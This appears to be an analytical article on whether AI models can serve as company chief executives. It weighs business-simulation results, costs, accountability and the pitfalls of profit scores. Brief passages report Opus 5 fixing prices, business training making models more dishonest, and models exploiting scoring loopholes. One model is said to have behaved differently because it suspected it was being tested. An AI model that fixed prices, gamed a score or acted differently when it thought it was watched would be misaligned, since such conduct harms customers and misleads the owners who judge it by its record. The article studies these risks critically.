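Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, describes the job as making "hundreds of decisions every week" with thousands of data points available, PYMNTS reports. A model would have a clear advantage in that part of the job, because it can read every support ticket and contract, work at night, and test a price change in minutes. The simulations partly support this, since GPT-5.5 found a pattern in NovaMind's failed negotiations that a busy founder could easily have missed. But models don't always use the data available to them. In EnterpriseArena, GPT-5.4 was relying on out-of-date cash balances when its lender failed.

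Another attraction of an AI chief executive is its low cost. In Chen and colleagues' July results, Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, or about 53 cents per day of managing NovaMind, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best run cost $153. But Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, losing the full $1 million each time. Those losses matter far more than any saving on a salary.

The same is true of large companies. A firm with $10 billion in annual revenue that pays its chief executive $20 million a year would save 0.2 percent of revenue by switching to a free model. If the model's decisions lowered the profit margin by half a percentage point, the owners would lose $50 million a year to save $20 million.

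The saving matters more to a small firm. A firm with sales of $1 million that pays its manager $120,000 spends 12 percent of its revenue on that salary. Model fees at the rate of Bottleneck Labs' second trial would be about $48,000 a year, so the firm would save about $72,000 if the model did the job equally well. This makes businesses like Skyfall's a sensible place to start.

A human chief executive may also cut research to raise the share price before selling their own shares, or buy a rival because bigger companies pay their leaders more. A model has no salary or share options to protect, but it can still do similar damage if its instructions reward the wrong thing, as Opus 5's price-fixing showed.

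The company that trains the model also influences its behaviour. Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* reports that Anthropic had left some business training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and that Andon Labs thought this training had made earlier versions both better at earning money and more dishonest. An owner who installs an update could therefore get a manager with different ethics without choosing to.

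Sam Altman objected that people want to know who is responsible for a company's decisions. Gizmodo replied that leaders like Altman have the power without the accountability. That is a fair complaint about how companies and courts treat executives, but it doesn't support putting a model in charge, because a model cannot lose money or go to prison. An owner can switch off a model without a severance payment or a boardroom fight, so it is easier to remove than a human manager. But the threat of removal gives a human manager a reason to be careful, and nobody has shown that it does the same for a model.

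A company could make a named person answer for everything the model decides. To answer honestly, that person would have to understand the decisions. If the model made 300 decisions a week and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 50 hours, and the company would again have a full-time human chief executive. Checking only the 30 largest would take five hours, but the person would also be answering for 270 decisions they had never seen.

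## What a profit figure shows about strategic reasoning

A person responsible for hundreds of model decisions they have never seen has to rely on the model's record, which in most of these tests is a profit or a bank balance. A high balance is evidence of strategic reasoning only if the model could earn it again and earned it by working out how the market behaves. A model can also reach the same balance through luck, a remembered answer or a gap in the simulator's rules.

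### Best, mean and median

GPT-5.6 Sol ran NovaMind, the start-up in CEO-Bench, three times. It finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two, both times around day 190. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its mean result is $3.8 million and its median is $0. For the other models, Chen and colleagues list only the best balance and the number of bankruptcies, but those two figures limit what the mean and median could be.

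| Model | Bankruptcies | Best | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | $4.2–8.4 million | $0–12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | $3.8 million | $0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million | $0.12–0.37 million | $0–0.37 million |

An investor who could fund a hundred such start-ups would look at the mean, because one success like Sol's pays for ten failures. An owner with a single company and $1 million would care more about the median, and on this evidence Sol would probably lose everything. Qwen 3.7 Max looks safer, but even its best run ended with far less than its initial $1 million.

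The best result shows only that Sol can find a plan that works. It also flatters unreliable models. A model that succeeds in one run out of three has a 70 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

With ten attempts the chance rises to 98 percent, although the model has not improved.

Even within a single run, the profit figure can depend on when the test ends. In its best July run, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point and finished with $33,000. If the test had stopped earlier, it would have ranked GPT-5.5 among the leaders.

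### What three runs on one seed can establish

With one success in three runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1 to 91 percent. Ten successes in thirty runs would narrow it to between 17 and 53 percent. Thirty runs at the price of Sol's best one would cost roughly $4,600 in model fees, a small sum for a much more precise estimate.

All three runs used seed 42, so Sol faced the same economic cycle and the same underlying sequence of random events each time. A harsher market is therefore an unlikely explanation for its two bankruptcies. But the runs don't test how Sol would do in other markets. A plan that suits seed 42 might fail if a competitor launched its product two months earlier.

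*CEO Arena* has 24 results for each model, but they come from only three seeds, and the eight results on each seed share most of the same rivals. The 24 results are therefore weaker evidence than results from 24 separate markets would be.

### Other explanations for a good score

The choice of score can hide what a strategist should care about. Among the 249 students who ran the battery maker, Allen and McDonald found almost no correlation (−0.07) between total profit and final-year revenue from the new technology, so a student's profit was a poor guide to whether they had prepared the company for the future. Some scoring choices matter less, and in *CEO Arena*, leaving out the value of unsold stock did not change the ranking.

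Profit also depends on how the goal is worded. With one added instruction, o3-mini went from being the best battery manager to soon losing its job, so its original score partly reflected how it had interpreted a vague task.

A score also depends on both the model and its harness. Chen and colleagues repeated their harness comparison with Fable 5 and Sol for their July revision, and both models again did worse in the commercial harnesses.

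Memorisation is harder to rule out. Allen and McDonald point out that a model can repeat a memorised solution only if it saw the solution in training and recognises the case. The invented names in the disguised version can stop the model from recognising the case, but they don't affect whether it saw the solution in training.

A model can also score well by exploiting loopholes. In EnterpriseArena, for example, borrowed money raises the score. A model that noticed this would deserve some credit for understanding the scoring rule, but its score would be weak evidence of how well it runs a lender. The problem could get worse if AI companies start training models for these tests. Csaszar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

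### When a model suspects a test

According to Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly in a vending simulation partly because it suspected it was being tested. This is the clearest sign so far that such suspicion can affect a business score, but it comes from one model in one simulation, and the model also made ordinary trading mistakes.

A model's suspicion that the business is simulated could raise or lower its score. The model may take risks it would refuse with a real company, which helps its score if the researchers report only the best run. It may also behave more honestly because it expects someone to read the record, and so miss discounts that a bluff would have won.

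The instructions can reveal to a model that it is in a simulation, since few real owners tell a manager that they will judge them solely on the bank balance after exactly one year. The disguise in the battery game may also reveal this, because "AeroBond Matrix" and "Quantum Storage Cell" sound like products from an invented company. Allen and McDonald checked whether models knew the old case, which could not show whether the models thought the company was real.

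Searching a model's notes for the word "test" would find some cases where it suspected it was being tested, but miss any where it didn't write the suspicion down. A better check would be to run the same company with two sets of instructions, only one of which says that it is a simulation. If the model made the same decisions under both, suspicion would matter little. If it took much bigger risks when told the company was simulated, its ordinary scores would be a poor guide to what it would do with real money.

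### What each comparison supports

A model that earns more than the average student has made a good first attempt by business school standards, but this falls short of managing like an experienced executive. The students' profits varied so much that, if they followed a bell curve, a model earning $20 million more than average would be ahead of only about 60 percent of the students.

Beating fixed rules is better evidence of adaptation, because the rules barely respond to what happens. The strength of that evidence depends on the rules, since those at NovaMind had the advantage of being tuned on the same seed and those in *CEO Arena* did not. GPT-6 Astra beat the *CEO Arena* rules by $116,000, which suggests that its decisions added something a steady plan could not.

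The do-nothing baseline answers a more basic question, which is whether the manager's decisions helped at all. The calculation is simple:

$$\text{value added} = \text{manager's result} - \text{result of doing nothing}$$

| Company | Manager | Result | Doing nothing | Value added |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NovaMind | Qwen 3.7 Max, best run | $365,346 | about $1,000,000 | about −$635,000 |
| *Business Arena* shop | Claude Opus 4.8, average | $93,946 | $74,000 | $19,946 |
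| *KiranaBench* shop | Gemma 4, average | −3,730 rupees | −114,995 rupees | 111,265 rupees |

Ranking by profit alone would put Qwen above Gemma, even though Gemma performed better. Qwen finished with money in the bank, but an owner would have been better off if it had never started. Gemma lost money but saved the shop from a much larger loss.

Researchers who compare a model's profit with the result of doing nothing have to define "nothing", and the definition can change the answer. An idle manager at NovaMind keeps the cash, while an inactive company in *CEO Arena* continues trading by a routine that the designers set up. The comparison also needs enough time, and the 77-hour trial of online businesses was too short.

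A model that earns more than it would have by doing nothing may have made one good choice and many bad ones. Earning less than that over a long run is more informative, provided somebody else has shown the company could make money.

### Looking at how the model decided

A 500-day run produces one final balance but about seventy weekly forecasts, and each forecast is right or wrong whether or not the company gets lucky. Measures of process such as forecast accuracy therefore give researchers more data than the final balance does, and they are closer to what "reasoning" means.

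They need a baseline too. On day 469 of its best run, Fable 5 had $12,587,222 and wrote a program to forecast its cash at the end. Its probability-weighted forecast was $12.534 million, and the run ended with $12.630 million. An error of 0.8 percent looks excellent, but simply assuming that the cash would not change would have given an error of 0.3 percent. A fairer measure compares the two errors:

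$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model's forecast}}{\text{error of assuming no change}}$$

Fable's skill on this forecast was about −1.2, and a score below zero is worse than assuming no change. Its central scenario, $12.603 million, scored about 0.4. The first weeks are a much harder test because Fable's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30, so a forecast of no change would have been 60 percent too high. That makes the opening weeks, which Chen and colleagues use, a sensible period to measure. In the July runs, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors in those weeks than three weaker models.

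How a model uses new information also shows how it reasons about strategy. On day 231, Opus 4.8 looked at about 16,000 customers whose renewals had come due that week. Of these, 85 percent had left. It separated customers who had joined by day 70 from newer ones, then compared cancellation rates across subscription plans. Among the early customers, 71 percent on plan A had cancelled, compared with 3 percent on plan B.

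The right response is less obvious. Plan A may have been bad value, in which case moving customers to plan B would keep them. Or it may have attracted people who were likely to leave anyway, in which case moving them would achieve little. Csaszar and colleagues rank strategic questions by how much causal understanding they require, and these two readings of Opus's figures fall on different levels. The examples in the right-hand column come from the tests above.

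| Question | Nearest example in the tests |
|---|---|
| What will happen if this continues? | Forecasting cash or cancellations |
| What happens if we do this? | Moving customers from plan A to plan B |
| What would happen if we did something we have never done? | Building up a new battery before it has a large market |
| What new kind of business would solve this problem? | Almost none, apart from the small online businesses in MMM-Bench |

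Process measures show only correlations with success. Among five of the July models, the share of development money spent on particular customer groups ranked the models in the same order as their success: 88 percent for Fable 5, 51 for Opus 4.8, 25 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 19 for GLM 5.1 and 11 for Grok 4.20. This doesn't show that understanding customers led to higher profits, because the fixed rules put 97 percent of development money into one group without any understanding of customers. A generally stronger model may also forecast better and earn more without the forecasts causing the earnings.

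To test whether Grok 4.20 went bankrupt because it didn't find the best advertising channel for each group, Chen and colleagues could tell it the channels and see whether it earned more. If it still went bankrupt, its failure to find them was a symptom of another problem. They could also run one company twice from the same saved point, with an important piece of news in only one run. If the model made the same decisions both times, it would not be using the news, however well it wrote about it.

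A model's own explanation is not reliable evidence of strategic reasoning. In a debate with Csaszar and colleagues, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman cites research in which models define a concept correctly but then fail to apply it, and other research in which their written reasoning proved fragile.

### Whether language models can only look backward

Some strategy scholars think that no score, however high, would show that a language model can reason strategically. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that predicting from data is different from reasoning from a theory. A language model learns patterns in what people have already written, while a person can believe something that the evidence does not yet support and then go out and produce the evidence. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and evidence a data–belief asymmetry. Their main example is heavier-than-air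 flight. A long record of crashes was good reason to expect another, but an inventor with a theory of why they happened knew what to test next.

In the 2026 debate, Felin asks readers to imagine a model trained on every scientific text up to 1633, when Galileo was defending the idea that the Earth goes round the sun. The model would predict that Galileo was wrong, because most of its texts contradicted him. Felin thinks the same problem applies to strategy, because firms gain an advantage by seeing value where others don't, while a model trained on past decisions learns what is usual. He cites Bonelli (2025), which found that venture capitalists who adopted data-driven tools backed more companies resembling past successes and fewer of the unusual ones that became very large.

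In the same debate, Felipe Csaszar replies that people also learn only from past experience, and that a computer can search far more combinations than a person can. Karim Lakhani of Harvard adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge. Even the Wright brothers built on thirty years of other people's research and failures. He also objects to comparing AI with a perfect reasoner, since people accept that dentists can diagnose cavities even though experienced dentists in one German study missed about half of them.

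The Galileo example is weaker than it first appears, because Galileo had a telescope as well as a library. A model that can only read cannot check the sky, but the agents in these business tests can change a price, buy market research and watch what happens. Felin and Holweg's argument therefore applies more strongly to a chatbot asked for a strategy than to an agent that can run experiments. Felin also cites Ranke-4B, a family of models that researchers in Zurich trained only on text from before fixed dates, such as 1913, and says that they repeat the dominant beliefs of their time. But these models are small, and most people in 1913 also repeated the dominant beliefs of their time. A fair test would compare a model's forecasts with those that people published in that year.

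Other papers in the journal issue partly support both sides. Csaszar and colleagues summarise a study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, who asked people and eight language models to match business problems with useful analogies. People often overlooked good analogies but rarely misused them, while the models rarely missed a good analogy but often suggested others that did not fit. This supports Lakhani's point about the breadth of the search and Felin's about the difficulty of knowing which idea is worth pursuing. In a study by Kanis and colleagues, giving people a language model broadened their picture of a strategic problem but did not improve their foresight.

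The battery game bears more directly on the dispute than the other simulations do, though it doesn't settle it. GPT-5 stopped funding the new product because it fitted current demand poorly, which is the backward-looking habit that Felin and Holweg describe. But if that habit followed from how all language models work, Claude Sonnet 4 should have done as badly, and it beat the average student. A high score in this game is still weak evidence against Felin and Holweg. Investing early in the technology that may replace you has been standard business-school advice for decades, so a model can win by applying an old theory to a disguised version of the case behind that theory.

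A better test would include situations where standard business advice fails. Suppose NovaMind had one group of customers who distrusted cheap software, so that raising the price brought in more of them. A model that followed the usual pattern would keep cutting the price and losing sales, while one that reasoned about its customers would use the lost sales to form a hypothesis and pay for a small trial at a higher price. Researchers could hide a different exception in each version of the simulation and score the trial as well as the profit.
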